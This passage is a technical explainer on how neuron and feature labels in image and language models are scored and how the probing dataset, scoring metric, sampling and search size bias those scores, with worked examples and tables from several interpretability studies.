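Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This is a strict test of activation coverage, because the label has to account for even the faintest activations, and OpenAI had claimed only that these labels account for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior". The 0.64 for detection accuracy is more damaging, because even a faint response counted as a success. Bills and colleagues had also seen signs of the problem, and their list of contributions credits one team member with first noticing that explanations were "overly broad".

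The wording of a label can also make it hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to". In a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be ingredients, other Italian dishes, or both. Other labels name a general concept and then a specific one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether that label predicts activity on a question mark. An evaluator who assumes it does will find a lower detection accuracy than one who assumes it doesn't.

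Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output. For example, they gave the model the text "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same sentence about 2000. If these neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences had much larger effects, so comparing activations directly with data was a better way to find influential neurons than using the written labels.

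### Generating images from the label

For image models, *CoSy* uses an image generator instead of searching for suitable inputs. The generator receives the label as a prompt and usually produces 50 images. The evaluator runs these and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, averages each activation map into one number, and compares the two groups' numbers.

The comparison uses AUC, the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more than an ordinary one, and a version of the mean activation difference:

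score = (mean on generated images − mean on ordinary images) ÷ standard deviation on ordinary images

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the neuron's own units, so evaluators can compare this score across neurons, unlike the plain difference.

Kopf and colleagues checked whether networks respond to generated images as they do to real ones. In four ImageNet classifiers, the output neuron for a class responded only slightly more strongly to generated images of that class than to photographs of it. For objects, prompts for a close-up gave the best results. Close-ups may make the test too easy, because a neuron that misses small or half-hidden dogs can still respond to every large, clear one.

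They then compared labelling methods on 50 neurons from each of six networks:

| Labelling method | Range of mean AUC across six networks | Networks where it had the highest mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.73–0.96 | 1 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78–0.95 | 5 |
| MILAN | 0.44–0.65 | 0 |

INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so it has an advantage on that score. MILAN did little better than chance, but some of its labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to depict in an image. A low score can therefore mean that the generator failed, even if the label is right. The same problem may explain part of the drop in scores that Kopf and colleagues found in earlier layers, where neurons often respond to colours and textures.

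### What the ordinary images leave out

The main weakness of this method is that it counts only the generated images as showing the labelled concept. Suppose a neuron is active on every image of a dog and on no others, and the control set is the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At least 5,900 of these show dogs, because 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. To test the label "dog", the evaluator generates 50 images of dogs but counts the 5,900 real ones as images without dogs.

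Treating this as a complete set of marks gives a perfect label an IoU of 50 ÷ 5,950, or less than 0.01. The AUC is much higher, at 0.94, because each generated dog image scores higher than the 88.2% of control images without a dog and ties with the rest. Evaluations with generated images therefore tend to use AUC, detection accuracy or the mean activation difference.

But the label "poodle" would also get an AUC of 0.94, because the neuron responds to generated poodles just as it does to other dogs. As with other incomplete marks, no formula can separate the two labels. The test is better at detecting labels that are too broad. If only 20 of 50 images generated for "animal" showed dogs, the AUC would be about 0.64. But "animal" would get a high AUC if the generator drew mostly dogs.

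Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining the generated images with a measure of activation coverage, as Huang and colleagues did for text. In the photograph example, raters could judge the 50 active photographs to measure activation coverage, and generated images could be used to measure detection accuracy. If the neuron responds to generated images as it does to real ones, combining the two measures gives the same F1 scores as before, with "dog" first. Each measure takes little work, and because their biases are opposite, combining them identifies the right label. But the raters have to see a fair sample of everything that activates the neuron. If they saw only the top ten photographs from the earlier example, "poodle" would score 1.00 on both measures and rank first.

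Oikarinen and colleagues' other remedy is to have a model judge every image, real or generated, instead of relying on the prompt. This supplies the missing marks but adds any errors the model makes.

### Correcting for the selection

Evaluators can also keep a biased selection and correct for it afterwards. Suppose raters judge all 50 active photographs and a random 50 of the 950 silent ones. Active photographs then make up half the sample instead of 5%, which distorts the correlation. To correct this, evaluators count each sampled silent photograph 19 times, because it represents 19 in the full set.

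On average, about 29 of the 50 silent photographs in the sample would fit "outdoors". Counted 19 times each, they stand for the 555 silent outdoor photographs in the full set. The correlations, calculated from these average counts, are:

| | dog | outdoors | poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 photographs | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Selected 100, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Selected 100, corrected | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

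Without the correction, "outdoors" overtakes "poodle". The sample contains relatively few of the silent photographs that count against "outdoors".

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on which silent photographs are sampled. The neuron misses ten dogs, and there is a 58% chance that none of them is among the 50 silent photographs in the sample, which would give an estimated detection accuracy of 1.00. If exactly one is in the sample, it counts 19 times and the estimate drops to 40/59 = 0.68. The true value is 0.80. Sampling more of the silent photographs that probably show dogs would make the estimate steadier.

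The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues does this with importance sampling, which means choosing inputs with unequal, known probabilities and weighting them accordingly. Correlation averages the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept value (each a distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation). Inputs with a large product affect the result most, so raters should see these more often. The concept values aren't known before the rating starts, so the image-text model SigLIP supplies rough estimates. The chance of choosing an image is roughly proportional to:

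size of (standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate)

A small constant gives every image some chance of selection. After the raters have judged the chosen images, each image receives a weight:

weight = (1 ÷ number of images in the dataset) ÷ chance of choosing this image

The estimated correlation is the average of weight × standardised activation × standardised rating. An image that is ten times as likely to be chosen gets a tenth of the weight, so on average the weights cancel out the extra selections. The means and standard deviations use the same weights. Because they come from the same small sample, the estimate can still be slightly biased, but it doesn't systematically favour broad labels as the uncorrected one does.

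SigLIP's mistakes mostly make the estimate noisier instead of biasing it. If SigLIP misses the dog in a photograph, raters are less likely to see that photograph, but it gets a large weight when they do.

In a trial with real raters, this method needed about 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Choosing images by activation alone, which doesn't require a model like SigLIP, was less efficient but still clearly better than uniform sampling.

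### Pooling noisy ratings

Because the raters are wrong about 13% of the time, even two agreeing raters aren't reliable for a rare concept. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, both raters will correctly say yes to about 76 of them. They will also both wrongly say yes to about 167 of the other 9,900, so most images with two yes votes don't contain the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, the probability of the concept before anyone rates the image. If raters err independently and 13% of the time, the rule becomes:

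odds after rating = odds before rating × 6.7^(yes votes − no votes)

Each yes vote multiplies the odds by 6.7, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones (0.87 ÷ 0.13). With a fixed prior of 1%, two yes votes raise the probability to 31%. SigLIP can instead supply a separate prior for each image, and if that prior is 50%, two yes votes raise the probability to 98%. With SigLIP's priors, the study needed about a fifth as many ratings to reach the same accuracy as with averaging or majority votes.

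Using SigLIP to set the prior reduces the number of ratings needed, but the result is no longer purely a human judgement. If SigLIP gives a concept a prior of 0.1%, two yes votes raise the probability to only 4%, so the prior effectively outweighs the raters' votes. The fixed prior is the same for all images, so it avoids this problem but needs more ratings.

The final study used two raters and 90 images for each pair of neuron and label. Oikarinen and colleagues put the cost at $720 for 1,000 pairs, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two methods. The trial suggested that the estimated correlation would typically be off by about 16% of its value with the fixed prior and 12% with SigLIP's. That trial covered only five neurons with clear labels such as "lizard", so errors may be larger for vague labels.

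### Which labelling methods did best

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Two of the methods, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, use large language models to write labels. MAIA can also generate and edit images to test its ideas. The weighted-sum method was limited to a single concept per label. The average correlations were:

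| Labelling method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The weighted-sum method came first in every column, and CLIP-Dissect was second overall. Oikarinen and colleagues say the language-model methods did worse partly because their quality was uneven and partly because they focus on the strongest activations, which can produce labels too specific to describe weaker activations.

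The weighted-sum method's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The method used SigLIP to choose its labels, so using SigLIP again as the prior may favour it. With the fixed prior, its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.03 to 0.02 on ResNet-50 and from 0.05 to 0.03 on the transformer, where the standard errors are almost 0.02. Scoring by correlation also favours the weighted-sum method, because it is the only one of the five methods fitted to the whole range of activations.

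SigLIP also affected which methods were included, because a preliminary comparison used its estimates to select them. Network Dissection and MILAN scored poorly there and were left out. Oikarinen and colleagues note that methods based on Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, might do better on earlier layers or scene classifiers, because Broden's concepts fit these better than they fit animal species. They also suggest that language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because the strongest activations of these features may show more fully what they respond to.

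### High scores in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can have tens of thousands of features, so simulation often takes too much compute. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced two tests that need less compute. Both give a language model the feature's label. In *detection*, the model picks out the texts that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. By scores of this kind, they found sparse autoencoder features much more interpretable than neurons.

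In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores show that a language model has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, including the original weights from before training. As another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the model couldn't recognise repeated tokens.

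For each autoencoder, they labelled 100 random features and computed the AUC for fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks.

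The labels for random networks may be correct. A token has the same embedding every time it appears, and random weights can preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. One feature of an untrained model fired on the word "papers" and was labeled accordingly. The low scores in the control support this explanation, because the control's features had no consistent words to respond to. The tests measure how well a label predicts activations, and a feature can be predictable even if the network has learned nothing.

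Unlike the untrained image networks with their default labels, the random language models have many features that respond to something specific, though often to just one word.

The choice of score may also hide differences between the networks. Fuzzing and detection use reversed AUC, which is lenient towards broad labels for rare features. In one random network, a feature that fired on "Stark" got a label about nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A label this broad might still score well if it fits few of the examples where the feature doesn't fire.

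Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference by measuring how many tokens activate each feature. They used entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and rises as it spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, so their features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. These features respond to many different words in a way that one label can predict, which is better evidence of learned concepts than a high average score. High entropy alone isn't enough evidence, because entropy was also high in the control, where the labels predicted almost nothing.

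## How the choice of dataset changes the label

A neuron can get a new label when researchers change the probing dataset, even if the network and scoring method stay the same. This is partly because a concept can become a label only if someone marked it in the data, and partly because most scores depend on how often the concept occurs. The dataset also determines which concepts appear together, and scores can't distinguish two concepts that always appear in the same pictures.

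### What Broden and ADE20K contain

Broden, the dataset that comes with Network Dissection, combines five older collections. ADE20K provides scenes, objects and parts of objects, and two collections of Pascal photographs provide more objects and parts. The other two provide materials and textures, and a program gave every pixel a colour name. Zhou and colleagues report the size of each category:

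| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The list also reflects decisions about wording. To combine the collections, Zhou and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and dropped labels with fewer than ten examples. A pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal is labelled "cat" and "leg" in Broden, along with its colour. A neuron that fires only on front legs therefore can't get a label that mentions the front.

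ADE20K is the part of Broden that researchers use most often on its own. Mu and Andreas took their 1,105 scene, object, part and colour concepts from it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) report in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* that one expert outlined everything in about 25,000 pictures and added a new name whenever something new appeared. This produced 2,693 names for objects and backgrounds and 476 for parts.

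Many names appear only a few times, while sky, walls, buildings and floors are very common. Marking every picture with the same fixed layout of these four would get 20.9% of the pixels right. The expert marked parts exhaustively only in the 2,000 validation pictures, so in the other pictures a neuron that detects wheels may fire on real but unmarked wheels, which lowers its score.

Even careful annotations depend on the annotator. When the same expert annotated 61 pictures again after six months, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. Some changes were in naming, such as "car" becoming "truck". In another 20 pictures, one outside annotator disagreed with the expert on 58.5% of the pixels, mainly because that annotator had marked far fewer objects. A second outside annotator disagreed with the expert on 75%.

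The way marks overlap also limits which compositional labels are possible. In Broden, one pixel can carry several marks. La Rosa and Gilpin tested their optimal search on an extended version of ADE20K with 847 concepts, where no pixel carries more than one. In that dataset, "table AND dining room" would cover nothing, and "table AND NOT dining room" would mean the same as "table". Only OR can improve a label in such a dataset, regardless of what the neuron responds to.

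### Neurons whose concept has no mark

If a dataset has no annotation for a neuron's concept, the search still returns the highest-scoring label available, which may be a broader concept. Suppose a neuron fires exactly on poodles, but the annotators marked dogs without distinguishing breeds. The neuron's IoU with "dog" equals the share of the dog area that belongs to poodles. If that share is one fifth, the IoU is 0.20, with an activation coverage of 1 and a detection accuracy of 0.20. If the share is below 4%, the neuron fails Network Dissection's cutoff even though it detects poodles perfectly.

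When a dataset lacks the right concept, the best available label can also be for something that appears near it. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron that seemed to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K has no concept for either, so the search returned "trade name", its label for the lettering on signs.

A longer list of concepts can help with labeling strong activations. With ADE20K's usual list, the labels La Rosa and Gilpin found for the strongest band of activations had an average IoU of 0.070 and a detection accuracy of 0.137. With the 847-concept version, the averages were 0.098 and 0.242. In the weakest band, IoU was 0.22 with both lists. We would expect this if neurons activate strongly for specific things that the shorter list lacks, while weak activations get a default label from either list. But the test with the longer list covered only 50 neurons,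 compared with 512 for the usual list, and a longer list also gives the search more chances to find a match by chance.

The worst mismatch occurs when the probing dataset has little to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin used scenes from ADE20K to label the network trained to tell bird species apart. Some of its neurons got labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The "pool table" score is higher than that of any of the ten units Bau and colleagues chose to showcase Network Dissection. The label may well predict where the neuron fires in pictures of rooms, but it doesn't help explain how the network recognises birds. People rated the relevance of such labels to the bird task at 1.51 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.30 for labels from the bird-specific list.

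### The same neurons labelled with ADE20K and Pascal

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested directly how much the dataset matters. They took a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes and ran Network Dissection on its last hidden layer twice, once with 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. In both runs, 123 neurons had a label with an IoU above 0.04. Of these, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. (The paper's appendix, which lists every neuron, puts the number at 69.)

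| Neuron | ADE20K label | IoU | Pascal label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as similar labels and the last three as very different ones.

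In the full list, seven of the 123 neurons got the label "pool table" from ADE20K but seven different labels from Pascal: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. Eleven neurons got the label "bus" from Pascal. Only two of these also got it from ADE20K, and the others got labels like "bookcase", "bridge" and "washer". Zhou and colleagues point out in the ADE20K paper that Pascal's photographs focus mainly on 20 kinds of object. An object such as a bus therefore has many more chances to match a neuron in Pascal than in a collection of general scenes.

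Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether a neuron's two labels differ because it responds to both concepts, such as horses and pool tables for neuron 239. Only seven of the 69 neurons passed the 0.04 cutoff for both of their labels, so the researchers conclude that neurons with several meanings don't explain the disagreement.

The check is weaker than it seems, since a concept's IoU can be low just because the concept is rare in the dataset. A neuron that responds to horses may fail the cutoff for "horse" in a dataset with very few horses.

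### How frequency changes the score

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that dogs appear in 0.5% of the pictures in ADE20K and 12.0% of those in Pascal. To see what this does to a score, suppose a neuron fires on 80% of pictures with a dog and 1% of pictures without one, in both datasets. If a share *p* of the pictures contain dogs, the neuron and a dog are both present in 0.8*p* of them. At least one of the two is present in all the dog pictures and in 1% of the others. So:

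IoU = 0.8*p* ÷ (*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

This is 0.27 in ADE20K and 0.75 in Pascal, although the neuron behaves in exactly the same way. In ADE20K, the few false alarms among 99.5% of the pictures outnumber the correct responses to dogs. Other scores change by different amounts:

| Score for "dog" | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Activation coverage | 0.29 | 0.92 |
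| Correlation | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last three scores stay the same because they depend only on how the neuron responds to pictures with dogs and to pictures without them. They are also the scores that don't penalise a label like "poodle" enough, so switching to one of them to avoid the effect of the dataset brings back that problem. Correlation, which did best in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, nearly doubles.

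Frequency can also change which label wins. Chairs appear in 16.7% of the pictures in ADE20K and 13.5% of those in Pascal. Suppose a neuron fires on 80% of dog pictures, 60% of chair pictures and 1% of the rest, and no picture shows both a dog and a chair:

| | ADE20K | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of "dog" | 0.035 | 0.46 |
| IoU of "chair" | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Network Dissection would label this neuron "chair" with one dataset and "dog" with the other. Correlation switches the same way, while detection accuracy and AUC give "dog" both times. The neuron responds to both chairs and dogs, yet on ADE20K its score for "dog" doesn't meet the 0.04 cutoff. So the low scores that Ramaswamy and colleagues found don't rule out that many of their 69 neurons have several meanings. A proper test would compare each neuron's response to pictures with and without the concept, for example using AUC.

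These calculations assume the same activation threshold for both datasets, but Network Dissection sets the threshold from the probing dataset's own activations. Suppose a neuron responds more strongly to every dog picture than to any picture without a dog, and researchers count it as active on the top 0.5% of pictures. In ADE20K, those are exactly the dog pictures, so the IoU is 1. In Pascal, the threshold is higher and the neuron counts as active on only one dog picture in 24, so the IoU is 0.04.

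The dataset with more dogs gave the higher IoU with a fixed threshold, but it can give the lower IoU with a top-percentage threshold. Researchers who compare datasets can avoid this reversal by setting the threshold on one dataset and using the same value on the other, but the frequency of dogs would still affect the IoU, as in the first calculation.

### Things that appear together

Detection accuracy depends on which dogs are in the pictures, but not on how common dogs are. The mean activation difference and AUC also depend on what the pictures without dogs show. If the neuron responds weakly to wolves, it will give false alarms more often in a collection with many wolves.

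Labelling is hardest when two things always occur together. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a neuron that might recognise all planes or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the dataset is in the sky, the data can't show which label is right. Pixel masks help a little because they show whether the neuron is active on the plane or on the sky around it, but not whether it would still fire on the plane if the sky were missing.

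Neuron 435 may be a case like this. Its label was "runway" with ADE20K and "airplane" with Pascal, and runways and airplanes often appear in the same picture. We could find out which label is better by looking at how the neuron responds to empty runways and to planes in the air.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found other differences of this kind in the pictures. Pascal's "bedroom" pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20K show whole bedrooms. The effect also appears in explanations of the network's predictions. They fitted a weighted sum of marked concepts to predict when the network would classify a picture as a cornfield. With ADE20K, the most important concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. The network was the same, so at least some of these concepts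 must depend on which pictures in each dataset it classified as cornfields.

### A neuron in BERT with three apparent meanings

Text collections differ from one another even more than picture collections do. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied the last layer of BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and read the ten sentences that activated it most.

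The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences could naturally conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

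Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a neuron appears to have a clear meaning in each collection, but that meaning doesn't hold in the next. They repeated the test on other neurons with four collections, adding another sample of Wikipedia as the fourth. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random set. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

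Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of those for random directions (arbitrary weighted mixes of all 768 neurons), and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The annotators therefore didn't just imagine the patterns in the top sentences, but finding a pattern doesn't show that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space these numbers define, and a simple classifier could use the numbers to identify which collection most sentences came from. Each collection therefore has its own group of similar sentences at the far end of a direction. Unusual sentences contribute too. In the Quora collection,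 the 1% of sentences most unlike the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, though the illusion remained when the researchers removed them.

Some meanings held across collections. The test was whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across five groups of sentences sorted by activation. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of all pairs of neuron and word passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce, since a random pair would do so less than once in a million. BERT's neurons therefore have some stable associations, but most of those visible in one collection are specific to it.

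Part of the problem is that the annotators read only the top ten sentences. Scoring a label such as "song titles" on every sentence would have revealed its flaw sooner, but only if the evaluator had included text other than Quora questions. Merging the collections might not have helped the annotators either. For most pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so the top ten sentences in the merged data would all have come from one collection.

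### Choosing the probing data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with data similar to its training data, and they suggest a way to measure the similarity. They replaced the scene network's final layer with a new one, trained it on the probing pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions, and checked how often it succeeded. Accuracy was 75.7% with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier probed with pictures from the same collection as its training data. By this measure, ADE20K suits the scene network better than Pascal does, but neither covers everything the network learned to distinguish.

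The advice makes sense for describing how a neuron behaves in normal use, and it would have prevented labels such as "pool table" in the bird network. The measure is less useful for choosing marks, because it doesn't take them into account. A dataset could match the training pictures perfectly and still have no mark for what a neuron detects.

Data similar to the training data also has a disadvantage, because it repeats the same coincidences. In the imagined pneumonia model, the neuron labelled "lung opacity" responds to hospital-specific markings. If most patients with lung opacity in the training data came from the hospital that uses those markings, the same would be true of similar X-rays, and "lung opacity" would get a good score. Testing the label on X-rays from another hospital would reveal the mistake.

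Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Researchers can combine this with the earlier recommendation by choosing a label using data like the training data, then testing it on data where the concept appears in different surroundings. If the label fails that test, they know that it describes the neuron only in the first setting. Some disagreement between datasets is normal, since even two samples of the same dataset can produce different labels.

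For images, the main obstacle is the shortage of suitable datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that very few large datasets have concept annotations, so most researchers use Broden whether or not it resembles their model's training data.

### Replacing human marks with a segmentation model

La Rosa and Gilpin try to remove this obstacle by generating the marks automatically. Open-vocabulary segmentation models can outline an object from its name, even if no object with that name was marked in their training data. CLIP-Dissect also avoids human marks, but it scores whole pictures and can't show where in a picture the concept is.

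The user writes a list of concepts and divides it into groups, such as bird species, colours and body parts. For each group, the segmentation model assigns every pixel the best-fitting concept. A pixel can therefore be marked "blue bird" in one group and "wing" in another, which makes labels with AND possible. The usual search then looks for the combination with the highest IoU. If the labels look wrong, the user can add concepts to a group and generate its masks again. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing shop concepts, the neuron previously labelled "trade name" got a label that included them and had a higher IoU.

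To compare the generated masks with human ones, they labelled 512 neurons of a scene network using ADE20K's pictures and its list of concepts. They also tried a segmentation model with a fixed list, similar to the one that Bau and colleagues used in 2020. The last column shows how many of the concepts in the labels were the same with human and open-vocabulary masks:

| Band of activations | IoU, human masks | IoU, fixed list | IoU, open vocabulary | Concepts in common |
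|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the generated masks cause no significant loss of quality. The average IoUs support this, as do ratings from 100 people, who found the open-vocabulary labels at least as accurate as those from human masks. But almost half of the concepts changed in the strongest band, where labels are most informative, so results for individual neurons can differ greatly even when the averages are similar.

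Some of these differences are harmless. One neuron got "CD player" from the human masks and "video player" from the generated ones, and both labels probably refer to the same kind of box-shaped device. In other cases the two concepts, such as traffic lights and roads, usually appear in the same pictures. But La Rosa and Gilpin found that 19% of all concepts were replaced by one that rarely or never appeared in the same pictures. They attribute these cases to neurons that respond to something missing from the list of concepts, such as a visual pattern, so neither kind of mask yields a good label.

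The slightly higher IoU in the strongest band may come from mistakes that the segmentation model shares with the network under study, rather than from more accurate masks. Both are neural networks trained on photographs. If both tend to confuse a vertical tank with an arcade machine, the generated mask and the activation will overlap on the tank, and "arcade machine" will get a good score. With human masks, the neuron's response to the tank would count as an error. La Rosa and Gilpin found vertical tanks that the segmentation model had marked as arcade machines.

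The results also depend on how the user writes the list of concepts. The segmentation model assigns every pixel one concept from each group, so it mislabels anything the list doesn't cover. Adding "background" or "other" can reduce these errors, but how well this works depends on the model's training. If one group contains both "animal" and "cat", the model labels each cat pixel as one or the other, depending on its training data. Adding a concept can also change the masks of the others in its group, because the model may assign some of their pixels to the new concept.

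Memory limits the number of concepts in a group, so a user can't test every common English word. Stripes, textures and other patterns are especially difficult, because the models learned from prompts such as "a photo of a dog", which suit objects better. Neurons in early layers often respond to these patterns, so labeling them may still require human annotations.

Revising the list brings back the problem of choosing and testing a label on the same data. A user who looks at a neuron's active regions and adds words for them is fitting the list to those pictures. The revised label therefore needs a test on new pictures, even if, as La Rosa and Gilpin argue, a bad suggestion does no harm because the search will ignore a concept that doesn't raise the IoU.

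## How much data a label needs

Even a dataset that suits the network and has complete marks is only a sample. A neuron that fires on 60% of all dog pictures might fire on 52% of those in one dataset and 67% in another. A label's score on a probing dataset is therefore an estimate of its score on the whole distribution, meaning all the inputs the dataset is supposed to represent.

A search makes the error worse because it picks the highest of many estimates. Suppose 200 concepts each appear in only ten pictures, the minimum in Broden, and a neuron fires on 20% of all pictures of each concept. For any one concept, the chance that the neuron fires on at least six of the ten pictures is 0.6%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 200 is 72%. The search would then report a detection accuracy of 0.60 or more for a concept whose real value is 0.20. With 1,000 pictures per concept,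 the highest of the 200 estimates would be only about 0.235.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with the reviewers' sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. After correcting for the number of components tested, none of the correlations were significant. The shuffled baseline is a similar check for label searches, and 20 shuffled searches can be enough. If the real search scores higher than all of them, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

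### A guarantee for the chosen label

Yan and colleagues calculate how large the error can be. They see label search as machine learning in reverse, so they can use the theory that bounds how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. They assume that the list of concepts is finite and that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

Suppose the measured score for a single concept is off by more than *r* with a probability of at most δ. With |C| concepts, the chance that at least one score is off by more than *r* could be |C| times as high, so *r* is set using the stricter level δ ÷ |C| for each concept. Every score is then within *r* of its real value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. INVERT's significance test lacks this correction.

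It follows that the chosen label is nearly the best one. The best concept's measured score is at most *r* below its real score. The chosen concept measured at least as high, and its real score is at most *r* below that. So:

real score of the chosen label ≥ real score of the best label − 2*r*

For accuracy, *r* comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value. With *n* inputs:

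*r* = √(ln(2|C| ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 independent inputs and 95% confidence, the margin of error on every label's measured accuracy is √(10.6 ÷ 20,000) = 0.023. The chosen label's real accuracy is then at most twice that, 0.046, below that of the best label in the list.

The error depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so it grows slowly as labels are added. It would be 0.014 for a single concept and 0.037 for all 12 billion three-concept labels that Mu and Andreas could have built. But the 2*r* guarantee also requires the search to find the highest-scoring label in the data, and beam search often misses it.

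*A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues) gives the formula for AUC. The formula divides the accuracy error by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the concept frequency. In the same example, the error is 0.077 for a concept in 10% of inputs and 0.73 for one in 0.1%. Chance and perfect AUC are only 0.5 apart, so an error of 0.73 provides no guarantee.

The error is so large because only ten of the 10,000 inputs contain the rare concept. Moving one of them from the top of the activation ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by about 0.1. Reducing the error to 0.023 would take about ten million inputs. Rare concepts also weaken the guarantee for the whole search, since any of them could score highest by chance.

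### The inputs that count

For the other scores, only some of the inputs count towards the sample size. Detection accuracy uses only inputs with the concept, activation coverage uses only inputs that activate the neuron, and IoU uses only inputs that do either or both. Yan and colleagues put these sample sizes into the accuracy formula in place of *n*. Their table of formulas defines them as shares of the dataset, but if they were shares, the error would never shrink as the dataset grew. Their appendix uses counts, which must be what they meant.

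If the neuron is active on 5% of the 10,000 inputs, the errors for 1,000 concepts are:

| Score | Inputs that count | Error, concept in 10% of inputs | Error, concept in 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| AUC | all, but unevenly | 0.077 | 0.73 |
| Detection accuracy | 1,000 or 10 | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| Activation coverage | 500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
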